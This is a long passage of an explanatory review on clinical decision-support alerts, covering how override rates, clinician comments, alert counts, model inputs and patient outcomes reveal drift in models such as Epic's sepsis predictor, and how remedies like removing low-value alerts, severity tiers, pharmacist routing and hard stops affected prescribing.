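The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a predictive model rather than a fixed rule. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts across four health systems as COVID-19 arrived. They used a threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| | Three weeks before first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
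|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert each day | 9% | 21% |

Alerts rose by 43 percent even though the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients. A nurse caring for the same number of patients as before would, on average, have received more than twice as many alerts.

Nurses at the University of Michigan reported that the model was alerting too much, and the university quickly responded by pausing the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Most of the model's alerts there had been false even before the pandemic, but the nurses still noticed when the alerts became much more frequent.

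Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so we don't know whether it had fallen. Hospitals had canceled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and even a perfectly accurate model would have flagged a larger share of them. The nurses had noticed a heavier workload, which is different from noticing that a smaller share of alerts was correct. They also knew that a new disease had arrived, which gave them a reason to suspect the model. They would have no such clue if a laboratory slowly changed how it reports its results.

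### Following a model as it gets worse

Clinicians who trust a model can make the opposite mistake and keep following it after it has become less accurate. This is automation bias, which includes both acting on wrong advice and failing to act because no advice appeared. It is more likely with a tool that is usually right than with a sepsis alert that is usually wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half received recommendations with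 deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The average score was 84.9 percent in the group with unchanged advice and 73.3 percent in the group with errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The participants' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the group with unchanged advice and 76.1 percent in the group with errors.

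The overall figures understate the effect of wrong advice, because half of the advice in the second group was sound. If those physicians did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, their first choice was right in about 62 percent of the altered ones, and wrong advice would have misled them in a substantial minority. Some of them may not have looked at the advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted it.

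The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. It also didn't test drift directly, because the physicians had no long run of good advice before the errors began. Such a run might have made them more trusting.

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that did build up that trust first. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

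| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Ten correct suggestions are few compared with the months a real model might perform well before it drifts. But the product was imaginary and the researchers chose the error rate, so the percentages may not carry over to a working radiology department. The experiment also measured whether the radiologists followed wrong suggestions, which is not quite the same as noticing that the system had become less reliable. A radiologist could grow suspicious of the system and still be misled by a particular suggestion.

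A clinician who overrides a model's alerts can still show automation bias by relying on the absence of an alert. In the Boston-area evaluation by Tuttle and colleagues, Epic's sepsis model did not flag 27,470 hospital stays, and 399 of those patients developed sepsis. A doctor who took the absence of an alert to mean "no sepsis" would have been right 98.5 percent of the time. If the model drifted until it caught only half as many cases, missed cases would rise from 399 to 724, but the doctor would still be right 97.4 percent of the time, so her assumption would seem almost as safe as before.

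A doctor who ignores the model completely, and so takes no reassurance from the absence of an alert, would not be misled when it drifted. Her patients would be no worse off, because they had not been benefiting from the model. She would also be unlikely to report the change.

### What regulators expect of clinicians

US rules for decision support depend partly on whether clinicians can check a recommendation for themselves. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance twice in January 2026. The January 6 version replaced one from 2022, according to a law firm's analysis, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). FDA issued the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on January 29, and still listed the January 2026 guidance as final in September.

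Decision support software is exempt from regulation as a device only if it meets four legal criteria. One is that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that developers give clinicians a plain-language description of how the software was built and tested, what data was used and how well the software performed. The software should also show relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data.

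A note about missing data could help a clinician spot drift caused by, for example, a laboratory result that no longer reaches the model. The test results would help less because they describe how accurate the software was when the developer studied it, not how accurate it is now. The reasons given for a recommendation would also help less, because a doctor can find them sensible in one case while the overall share of correct recommendations falls. If an alert fails to appear, the doctor has no recommendation to review.

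The FDA recognizes some of these limits. Its definition of automation bias includes failing to act because no prompt appeared, and it says the bias is stronger when people must act urgently. For that reason, it does not accept that clinicians can independently review software meant for critical, time-sensitive decisions, so such software still counts as a medical device. This probably includes a model that predicts sepsis within hours.

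Warnings about drug interactions and allergies, by contrast, are among the FDA's examples of software that can be exempt. The guidance requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for a warning, but they might not review it.

The European Union's AI Act makes a similar assumption about human oversight. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that their overseers can understand the systems' limits, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, stay aware of automation bias, and decide not to follow the output. This comes closer than the FDA guidance to expecting a person to notice drift, although a hospital could assign oversight to someone other than the clinician using the system.

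Those duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. According to National Law Review, an amendment to the Act that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. The law firm Cobalt gives August 2, 2028 as the new date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The rules could also change before then. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the European Commission will be able to limit how the Act applies where a sector's own laws already have similar requirements. The legal news site Mondaq describes a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make medical device law the main set of rules for AI in devices. The Act as it stands also requires developers to monitor high-risk systems after they go on sale, so users are not left to detect drift alone.

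## Can records of overrides reveal drift that individual clinicians miss?

A single clinician sees too few alerts to notice drift reliably, but the hospital's log combines every clinician's responses, so the override rate might reveal it. How much the rate changes depends on how well clinicians tell correct alerts from false ones.

### How far does the override rate move?

Let H again be the share of correct alerts that clinicians accept, and F the share of false ones. The earlier formula rearranges to:

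acceptance rate = F + PPV × (H − F)

If the model's PPV changes while H and F stay the same, the first F cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other:

change in acceptance rate = (H − F) × change in PPV

The override rate moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. If clinicians accepted every correct alert and no false ones, H − F would be 1, and the override rate would rise by one percentage point for each point of PPV lost. The override rate would stay the same however far PPV fell if clinicians were equally likely to accept both kinds of alert, because H − F would be zero.

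The table shows what happens when PPV falls from 12 to 6 percent, so that half of the correct alerts become false ones. The last column gives the number of alerts a hospital would need in each period, before and after the change, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The inputs are illustrative, although the second row uses the rough estimates of H and F from the Seoul emergency department.

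| Clinicians | H | F | Override rate before | Override rate after | Alerts needed per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 0.90 | 0.02 | 87.4% | 92.7% | about 500 |
| Similar to Seoul | 0.46 | 0.03 | 91.8% | 94.4% | about 1,500 |
| Mostly dismissive | 0.15 | 0.04 | 94.7% | 95.3% | about 17,000 |
| Random | 0.10 | 0.10 | 90.0% | 90.0% | no number is enough |

Ten doctors who together receive 100 alerts a month would take five months to accumulate 500 alerts and 14 years to accumulate 17,000. A large hospital group could reach 17,000 much faster. At the low threshold tested at Mass General Brigham, the Epic model would have flagged about 250 visits a day, or 17,000 in about ten weeks. These figures are minimums because the calculation treats every alert as independent. Repeat alerts for the same patient tend to get the same response, so they add less information than independent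 alerts would.

Even with enough alerts, a hospital could not be sure what had caused the change. Among the mostly dismissive clinicians, drift raises the override rate by less than 0.7 points, and the rate would rise just as much without drift if they began accepting 3.25 percent of false alerts instead of 4 percent. Among the attentive clinicians, the rise from 87.4 to 92.7 percent could mean that the model's PPV had halved, or that the model was as good as ever and the clinicians were missing more correct alerts, with H falling from 0.90 to 0.46. The log would look the same in both cases, although the first calls for repairing the model and the second for finding out why clinicians have stopped responding.

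Drift may also change how clinicians behave. If a run of false alarms makes them trust the alerts less, H will fall along with PPV, and the override rate will rise more than the formula predicts. The larger rise would make drift easier to detect, but it would also make it harder to estimate the size of the drift from the override rate.

Missed cases need not affect the override rate, because the formula has no term for sensitivity. Suppose a model sends 100 alerts a month, of which 10 are correct, and misses 5 cases of sepsis. Half of the wards then stop sending it data. The model now sends 50 alerts a month, of which 5 are correct, and misses 10 cases. Its PPV is still 10 percent, so clinicians who respond as they did before will have the same override rate.

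### Counting alerts instead of overrides

An override rate that is already high may reveal little, as an inventory of alerts at the Mayo Clinic shows. Al Wahsh and colleagues found about 1,500 different interruptive alerts in the first half of 2023, and eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of the eleven fired at a steady rate, and their average override rate was 95.0 percent. The other three surged during the period, but their average was nearly the same, at 95.3 percent. The average for all the remaining alerts was 74.9 percent.

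Ranking alerts by override rate would have identified troublesome ones but would not have distinguished surging alerts from steady ones. A graph of how often each alert fired did show the difference. One of the three, an isolation alert, surged around the end of universal masking and came to account for almost a tenth of overridden alerts.

The study reports averages for each group, not the isolation alert's override rate before and after the surge, so that rate may have risen somewhat. But it was probably already too high to rise much. If clinicians override 95 of every 100 alerts, and the alert then fires twice as often with no more acceptances, the override rate rises only to 97.5 percent.

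The graph did not show what caused the surge. A panel of more than 30 experts was unfamiliar with the alert, so the researchers interviewed the people who maintained it and the staff who received it. Most of the overrides came from one site, where bedside nurses thought checking isolation precautions was the infection control team's job. Many of the nurses were also new. The researchers recommended sending the alert silently to infection control staff instead.

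A steady, very high override rate can still be useful, because it may point to a lasting fault in an alert's design. Mayo clinicians overrode 99 percent of alerts warning that a new patient's home medicines had not been verified. The panel said that pharmacists and physicians share the task of verifying them, and that the alert fired if a physician opened the record before the pharmacist had finished.

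Counting alerts can also uncover faults that produce no overrides. In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (2017), Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues examined five years of data on 226 rules at Oregon Health & Science University. One researcher looked at a graph of each alert's history and found 21 that seemed odd. Four turned out to be malfunctions, eight had harmless explanations and nine remained unexplained. Neither users nor the analysts who maintained the alerts had noticed any of the four malfunctions.

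In three of the four cases, alerts failed to appear when they should have. One was meant to appear when a doctor ordered the blood thinner enoxaparin without using the hospital's standard set of orders. It depended on a dummy entry in the drug list, and during routine maintenance someone added the real drug, which the rule did not recognize. The number of alerts fell from between 60 and 100 a month to fewer than 10. Another alert reminded staff to give flu vaccines before discharge, but nobody had switched it back on for two of the winters.

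The researchers also tried to automate the search with control charts, which set limits around an alert's usual count. An alert that normally fires 100 times a month would have limits of about 70 and 130, three standard deviations on either side of the average. A count outside the limits triggers a check, as does a long run of months on the same side of the average. Among the rules the charts could be applied to, they flagged 18 of the 19 whose graphs had looked odd to the reviewer, but also 44 that had looked normal, so only 29 percent of their flags matched the reviewer's. This comparison measures agreement with one reviewer's visual judgment, not how well the charts find real malfunctions, most of which may have remained unknown.

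*Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* compares six statistical methods on four malfunctions that researchers already knew about, and every method found them. Finding unknown faults is harder, because someone monitoring hundreds of alerts does not know which one is broken. If the charts raise too many false alarms, the people who maintain the alerts could start ignoring the charts too.

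### What clinicians write when they override

At Partners HealthCare, which includes Brigham and Women's Hospital, a student researcher happened to notice that some comments clinicians typed while overriding alerts sounded furious. In *Cranky comments* (2019), Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then tested whether such comments could be used to find broken rules.

Over almost two years, 282 rules showed alerts, and 120 of them received at least ten comments. A reviewer read up to 50 comments for each of the 120, 4,868 in total, and compared them with the patients' charts and the rule's logic. A second reviewer checked the conclusions. They classed 62 of the 120 rules as broken, meaning that at least one alert had fired contrary to the rule's logic. Another 13 worked as written but did not account for something important in the chart.

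The reviewers counted a rule as broken if it produced even one wrong alert, so some of the 62 may have worked well most of the time. But they did not examine the other 162 rules, some of which were probably faulty too.

Some comments led almost directly to the fault. When an alert warned that a patient taking the heart drug digoxin had low potassium, one clinician commented that the patient's level was 4.3, which is normal. The rule was treating any text in the result field as a low value, including notes that the blood sample had been damaged. Correcting this reduced the number of alerts from 977 to 474 a week.

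Reading thousands of comments takes time, so the researchers tried three ways of ranking the 120 rules to see which would put the faulty ones (broken or improvable) at the top. The first used how often an alert drew a comment, and the second used the share of comments containing irritated words or punctuation from a list. For the third, the researchers trained a simple statistical classifier on comments they had labeled by hand. The middle column of the table gives each method's chance of ranking a faulty rule above a sound one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

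| Ranking method | Chance of ranking a faulty rule higher | Faulty rules in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of comments per alert | 0.487 | 8 |
| Irritated words | 0.723 | 16 |
| Trained classifier | 0.738 | 17 |

Ranking rules by their number of comments was no better than a random ranking, which would have put about 12 faulty rules in the top 20. The content of the comments was informative, and a list of words expressing annoyance worked almost as well as the classifier. The hospital group began emailing all of the previous day's comments to the people who maintain the alerts, with the cranky ones highlighted, rather than using either method as a filter.

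Clinicians' comments can reveal a fault that an alert has had since it was launched. A graph of alert numbers cannot reveal such a fault because it causes no change over time. In one case, clinicians complained that an alert about blood levels of cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system, was firing for patients who used it only as eye drops. The number of alerts did not drop noticeably after the hospital corrected the rule.

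A larger program covered Mass General Brigham (formerly Partners) and Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement*, Rubins, McCoy and colleagues (2022) counted 623,270 override comments made between January 2019 and June 2022, but clinicians commented on only 1.8 percent of alerts at Mass General Brigham and 0.9 percent at Vanderbilt. Both sites also put smiling, neutral and frowning faces on each alert, which opened a feedback form. Clinicians submitted only 2,639 comments through the form, though these reached the maintenance team immediately.

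The speed helped when someone accidentally released a test version of an alert about monoamine oxidase inhibitors, a class of antidepressants that can interact dangerously with anesthesia. The alert fired for every adult patient, and complaints arrived within minutes of the clinics opening. The team fixed it within four hours, before the help desk's report would normally have reached them.

In another case, a single comment revealed a faulty rule. An anesthesiologist received an alert that a heart surgery patient had not received a beta blocker, and replied that the patient already had. The rule's list of beta blockers left out carvedilol, the same omission that clinicians had complained about in an alert studied by Aaron and colleagues. After the team added carvedilol, the alert fired 97 percent less often.

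Comments on sepsis alerts were less helpful for finding faults. One of the sites launched eight rule-based sepsis alerts and received constant complaints that the patients were not septic. The team concluded that the main problem was a lack of explanation, so it changed each alert to show the vital signs and test results that had triggered it. The alerts fired as often as before, but clinicians seemed to like them better.

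This limits what comments can reveal about drift. Someone can check a comment like "Already received beta blocker", and it shows that the rule is wrong. "Not septic" describes an ordinary false alarm, which is not by itself a sign of drift, so a hospital would have to track whether such comments were becoming more common. Rubins and colleagues excluded predictive models from their study because neither site had yet built an equivalent way to collect feedback on them.

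Language models make it easier to read comments in bulk. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, reported that Vanderbilt clinicians wrote 85,886 comments in one year. The researchers had GPT-4, a model now several generations old, summarize 3,919 comments on eight alerts, and two physicians did the same by hand. Five experts, who did not know who wrote each summary, rated GPT-4's as more complete (3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for the physicians') and about equally clear, accurate and useful.

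The experts rated the summaries but did not assess whether anyone had found a fault by reading them. A summary of the main override reasons could easily leave out the one comment about carvedilol. A monthly count of each reason, which the study did not include, might be the most useful output for detecting drift.

All of this requires clinicians to record meaningful reasons for overrides. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, studied two hospitals in Riyadh, where doctors overrode 95.2 percent of 4.4 million drug alerts. The software required them to choose a reason from a menu and then prompted them to type one. They chose "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7 percent of overrides and "physician approved override", which also gives no reason, for another 43.4 percent.

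Doctors typed something for 13,461 overrides, less than half a percent of the total, and 68 percent of those entries were nonsense such as "Gjgfh". Only about one override in 1,000 had a readable explanation. The Boston and Nashville comments may have been more useful partly because clinicians who had nothing to say could usually leave the box empty.

### Training models on overrides

If overrides contain clinical judgment, developers could use them to train a model as well as to monitor it. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose treating each override as a clinician's preference for another action. Developers train chatbots in a similar way, by having people choose between two answers. The proposal is for chronic disease recommendations, where the same clinicians see the same patients for months and the software can record how the patients fare.

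The researchers recognize that an override does not always mean the advice was bad. They sort overrides into five types:

- **Context:** the clinician knows something about the patient that the software does not.
- **Judgment:** the clinician has the same information and disagrees.
- **Workflow:** the clinician agrees but has no time or staff to act.
- **Protocol:** a local rule requires something else.
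- **Capability:** the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to follow the advice.

They worry most about the last type. Suppose 35 of 50 primary care clinicians decline to start a recommended heart failure drug because they have never prescribed it. A model that counted votes would classify the advice as wrong and stop giving it. The researchers call this suppression bias. To prevent it, their method estimates each clinician's skill in each area and gives more weight to those with more skill.

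None of the five types covers a clinician who dismisses advice unread. In the earlier table, 120 of every 1,000 alerts would be correct, and the mostly dismissive clinicians would override 102 of them. If each override were used as a correction to train a model, 85 percent of the model's correct alerts would be labeled as errors. With the attentive clinicians, the share would be 10 percent, or 12 of the 120.

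The weighting might not solve this. The method estimates clinicians' skill partly from how well the model predicts their choices. If most clinicians dismiss nearly every alert, the model can predict their choices well by learning that they prefer to do nothing, and might then rate them as skilled. The researchers accept that their method could settle on a shared bias in this way, so they would reject any trained model whose preferred actions were associated with worse patient outcomes.

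Such training could also hide the damage it causes, because clinicians can't override a recommendation the model no longer makes, and so no new data would show that dropping it was a mistake. Singh and colleagues warn that the override rate would be low and the system would appear to work well while some patients went without care they needed. They suggest occasionally testing recommendations the model has dropped and checking its advice against clinical guidelines. The proposal comes from work at a single company, and the researchers had not yet reported any test of its predictions.

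### Watching the model's inputs and the patients

Hospitals can also monitor the data that enters the model. If a laboratory changes the code for a blood test, the share of patients with a result drops to zero that day, long before anyone could count extra cases of missed sepsis. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tested this idea on medical scans. It also tracked the model's outputs and how often people agreed with them. Most of the scans it flagged as unusual had real problems, such as bad positioning. Agreement varied from site to site, so a single standard for normal agreement might not suit every hospital.

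Changes in the inputs do not show whether the model has become less accurate. A hospital may start testing more patients without harming the model's predictions. The predictions can also get worse while the inputs look the same, because a new disease or treatment has changed what those inputs mean.

Overall measures of accuracy can miss a problem as well. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two hospitals over several years. At one hospital, alerts and false alarms gradually increased for all three, probably because staff were recording more observations per patient. The share of patients who developed each condition stayed about the same, and so did the models' ability to rank sicker patients above healthier ones. A hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed the increase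 in false alarms.

Patient outcomes alone can't show whether a model has drifted, because a correct alert can look false if it leads to treatment that works. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 20 would get worse without treatment. If the alerts lead to treatment that prevents 10 of them from getting worse, the model's positive predictive value appears to be 10 percent instead of 20. If staff respond faster the next year and prevent 15 of the 20 from getting worse, it appears to fall to 5 percent. The model is as accurate as before, and the apparent decline comes from better care.

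Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, propose a partial solution in which a hospital could look only at patients who did not get the extra treatment, since the alert has not altered their outcomes. The model considered most of these patients low-risk, so their overall rate of illness is misleading. The researchers therefore compare patients with the same predicted risk over time. If 30 percent of untreated patients with a score of 30 percent used to fall ill and 45 percent now do, the model has drifted.

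This works if treatment depends only on the score and other recorded facts, or if any unrecorded influence on treatment stays the same over time. The second condition would fail if clinicians began to suspect the model and relied more on their own impressions. In one simulation where they did this when the model drifted, the chance of detecting the drift fell by 30 percent.

Feng and colleagues detect small changes with a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up departures from the model's predictions. Suppose a hospital expects 10 cases a month among a group of patients and sees 12, 13, 12 and 13. No single month is remarkable, but after four months the total excess is 10. The chart raises an alarm when the running total passes a set limit.

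The researchers tried the method on past records from patients at risk of nausea after surgery. Monitoring started in December 2019, and the alarm came in late 2020, although the change appeared from the chart to have begun in May. The pandemic had altered who was having surgery, and the department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. The method detected a real shift, but months late and without identifying the cause.

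Overriding alerts can make drift easier to detect from patient outcomes. In the simulations, when clinicians treated nearly everyone the model called high-risk, few untreated high-risk patients remained to observe. When drift mainly affected that group, detection took much longer than when clinicians ignored the model. A hospital where everyone dismisses the alerts would therefore have a nearly useless override log but relatively clean outcome data.

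The table compares the five signals.

| Signal | What else can change it | Drift it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Fatigue, new staff, a redesigned alert | Missed cases, or almost any drift if clinicians dismiss nearly everything |
| Written comments | Clinicians' patience and willingness to type | Missed cases and gradual changes |
| Number of alerts | More patients, or sicker ones | Alerts that move to the wrong patients |
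| Model inputs | New tests or equipment | A change in what the same inputs mean |
| Patient outcomes | Treatment prompted by the alert | Recent drift, because outcomes take time |

Guidance usually recommends monitoring several signals because each can miss different problems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists clusters of overrides alongside alert rates, incident reports and software changes. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* includes override rates in a similar list. Using override rates as one signal among several seems reasonable. A sudden jump is worth investigating, but a flat rate is poor evidence that a model is still accurate.

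A hospital can also check a small random sample of alerts directly. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends random audits for a related problem, in which software grades a clinical AI system's work and clinicians check some of the grades. It proposes CUSUM charts to track how often the clinicians disagree with the grades. The same approach could work for alerts, with reviewers judging whether each sampled alert was right.

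If reviewers judged every alert correctly, they would need about 350 alerts from each period to detect the fall in PPV from 12 to 6 percent, compared with 17,000 overrides by the mostly dismissive clinicians. To find missed cases, reviewers would have to start with patients who developed sepsis and check whether the model had flagged them. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 62 to 31 percent would take about 40 such patients per period. Real reviewers would need more cases because they make mistakes and, as in Seoul, often disagree about whether an alert was right.

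## What reduces overriding, and are patients safer for it?

A hospital can lower its override rate by switching off useless alerts, but also by making alerts impossible to dismiss or hiding correct alerts that doctors tend to ignore. The override rate alone therefore can't show whether a remedy helped patients. Few studies of remedies measured anything closer to patient harm than whether a prescription changed.

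### Removing low-value alerts

In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore, stopped alerting clinicians to intermediate-severity drug interactions and kept only the alerts for severe ones. Its commercial database graded interactions as mild, intermediate or severe, and mild ones had not triggered alerts before the change either. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after.

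The share of drug orders that set off at least one alert of any kind fell from 25.6 to 16.0 percent. Clinicians canceled 5.3 percent of the orders that set off alerts before the change and 7.4 percent after it, a relative increase of about 40 percent in the acceptance rate. The number of canceled orders still fell, from about 3,280 to 2,910, because there were far fewer alerts.

An order could set off several alerts in one window, and a single click answered them all. The researchers also looked at orders with only one alert, so that they could match each response to a specific alert.

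| Type of alert | Alerts before | Accepted before | Alerts after | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 19,217 | 2.1% | 4,461 | 3.9% |
| Duplicate drug | 18,544 | 7.7% | 23,290 | 7.7% |
| Drug allergy | 2,274 | 21.4% | 2,199 | 17.9% |

Acceptance of interaction alerts nearly doubled, but clinicians may not have changed their behavior at all. The acceptance rate before the change combines intermediate and severe alerts, which the researchers could not separate. They had expected the change to remove about three quarters of interaction alerts. With that mix, if clinicians had always accepted 3.9 percent of severe alerts and 1.5 percent of intermediate ones, the combined rate would have been 2.1 percent, as observed.

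The other two rows are a better test of alert fatigue, because the rules for those alerts stayed the same. Clinicians accepted duplicate-drug alerts as rarely as before and allergy alerts slightly less often, so there was no sign that fewer interruptions had restored their attention. At Brigham and Women's, acceptance recovered slightly when the hospital removed its lowest tier of alerts. The Baltimore software may also have kept acceptance low by showing every alert in the same font and color, and only when the clinician signed the orders. The Baltimore study did not measure harm.

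A randomized trial in intensive care had a better result. In *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (*The Lancet*, February 2024), Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues tested software that showed alerts only for drug combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. Nine Dutch units switched to it in random order between September 2018 and September 2019, a stepped-wedge design like that of the SCREEN sepsis trial. The analysis covered 9,887 patients who received at least two drugs.

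The researchers counted the high-risk drug combinations that patients received, rather than how clinicians responded to the alerts. The average was 35.6 per 1,000 drug administrations without the tailored alerts and 26.2 with them, a drop of 26 percent. After the researchers adjusted for differences between units and patients, the drop was 12 percent (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 18), or about four fewer combinations per 1,000 administrations.

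The 12 percent figure combines the effects of two changes. Five of the units replaced their existing interaction alerts with the tailored set, while the other four had no such alerts before and received them for the first time. In the trial, a short list of relevant alerts worked better than what the units had before, but the results don't show how much of the benefit came from removing irrelevant alerts.

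*Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a review in German, reports that patients in the trial also had shorter stays in intensive care and that staff properly monitored more of the high-risk combinations. This is the best evidence for any of the remedies, although risky combinations do not always cause injury.

### Severity tiers and patient context

A hospital can keep its lesser alerts but make serious ones look and behave differently. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals and found that clinicians accepted 29 percent of middle-tier alerts at the hospital that separated its alerts this way and 10 percent at the one that did not. But tiers help only if an alert's assigned severity matches the actual danger. The Baltimore paper cites a study that found no correlation between an alert's official severity and the number of clinicians who thought the hospital could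 safely turn it off.

It also cites a study of QT alerts. Limiting them to the drugs that most obviously lengthen the QT interval would have identified fewer than half of the patients at risk of torsades, and the remaining alerts would have been no more accurate. Much of the risk came from the patient's condition, which a grade for the drug pair does not include.

An alert can check the patient's condition directly. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* (Smith, Lanham and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of such alerts at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The alerts covered two common blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban, whose doses depend on details such as kidney function. They appeared only when a prescription conflicted with the drug's official instructions for that patient.

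Over nine months, 134 prescribers received alerts in 243 encounters, and they changed the prescription in 83 of them (34.2 percent). That is far above the acceptance rate for most drug alerts. Each prescriber received alerts in fewer than two encounters on average, so the alerts' rarity may have helped as much as their accuracy. Both groups in the trial received alerts and differed only in whether the alert offered a referral to a pharmacist, so the trial can't show how many errors prescribers would have corrected without an alert.

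A manual check found that 16 of the 243 alerts (6.6 percent) were false because the software could not read instructions typed as free text, such as "take a half-tablet twice daily". Prescribers left the order unchanged in almost two thirds of encounters, so most of those overrides had some other cause. More than half of the alerts concerned apixaban doses that were too low, and some prescribers may have chosen a low dose for fear of bleeding.

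### Sending alerts to another role

A prescriber in the middle of a visit may be the wrong person to receive an alert. In *Implementing prescriber-pharmacist collaboration to improve evidence-based medication prescribing*, Barnes, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested an alternative in the same health system. Each morning, software checked outpatients' existing prescriptions for blood thinners of this type and sent a passive message if a change in a patient's weight, age or kidney function meant the dose no longer fit. The researchers randomly assigned each prescriber either to receive these messages or to have them sent to a specialist pharmacist.

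Within a week, 26 percent of the messages to prescribers and 21 percent of those to pharmacists had led to a changed prescription, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The pharmacists could not change prescriptions themselves, so they had to contact the prescriber. They spent an average of 7.9 minutes on each message, or about 38 minutes for each changed prescription.

The pharmacists made more changes than prescribers when the dose was clearly wrong. Many of the other messages concerned patients close to a cutoff, such as someone whose weight kept crossing it. Leaving the dose alone may have been right for those patients, so a change rate of 21 percent is not necessarily poor.

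The alerts also malfunctioned during the trial. An upgrade to the record system in May 2024 stopped the software from checking newly written prescriptions, and the median number of messages fell from 28 to 9 a month.

Pharmacists can also find problems that no alert identifies. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* describes a hospital in Erlangen, Germany, that had already adjusted its software to local needs. Ward pharmacists still judged only 105 of 1,799 alerts (5.8 percent) to be correct and relevant to the patient. For 150 patients discussed on ward rounds, alerts led to 86 interventions. The pharmacists' own review of the patients' medicines led to another 158, nearly two thirds of the total, which would not have happened if they had only sorted alerts.

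### Hard stops

A hard stop makes overriding impossible, or at least much harder. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomized trial that Strom's team published in 2010. The trial concerned the blood thinner warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in the San Francisco overdose. Taking both makes bleeding much more likely.

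At two hospitals in Philadelphia, pharmacists already telephoned clinicians who prescribed the pair. Starting in August 2006, researchers randomly assigned almost 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners either to keep getting these calls or to get a nearly hard stop. The second group saw a window with the warning that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. They could go ahead only by calling the pharmacy or stating that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia.

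After 111 of 194 alerts (57 percent), the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the control group, the software recorded when the alert would have fired but did not show it, and clinicians did not reorder the drug in 20 of 148 cases (13.5 percent). The effect was largest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the groups still differed at the end.

The ethics board had at first questioned whether it was right to withhold such an obviously useful alert from the control group. It later stopped the trial early because of what happened to four patients in the alert group:

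- One patient waited three days for the antibiotic.
- A critically ill patient did not receive the antibiotic as a preventive treatment.
- Two patients had their warfarin delayed, one by a day and the other by three days.

The patients' records showed no infection or clotting problem that the delays could have caused. But the alert delayed or prevented needed treatment for about 8 percent of the 52 patients for whom it fired.

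Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that the trial can't show whether the alert did more good than harm. Finding out would have required reviewing the records of patients who received both drugs and counting the injuries. The trial does show that a hard stop is risky for a combination that some patients need. A soft stop is also risky, since doctors at Brigham and Women's overrode 87 percent of alerts for the most severe interactions once the software let them.

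### A kidney alert and deaths at two hospitals

Alerts can also fail even when they are correct and clinicians respond to them. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested an alert for a sudden decline in kidney function, which doctors often miss because it causes no symptoms. The trial included 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. The software detected the condition from blood tests and randomly assigned each patient to a visible or silent alert.

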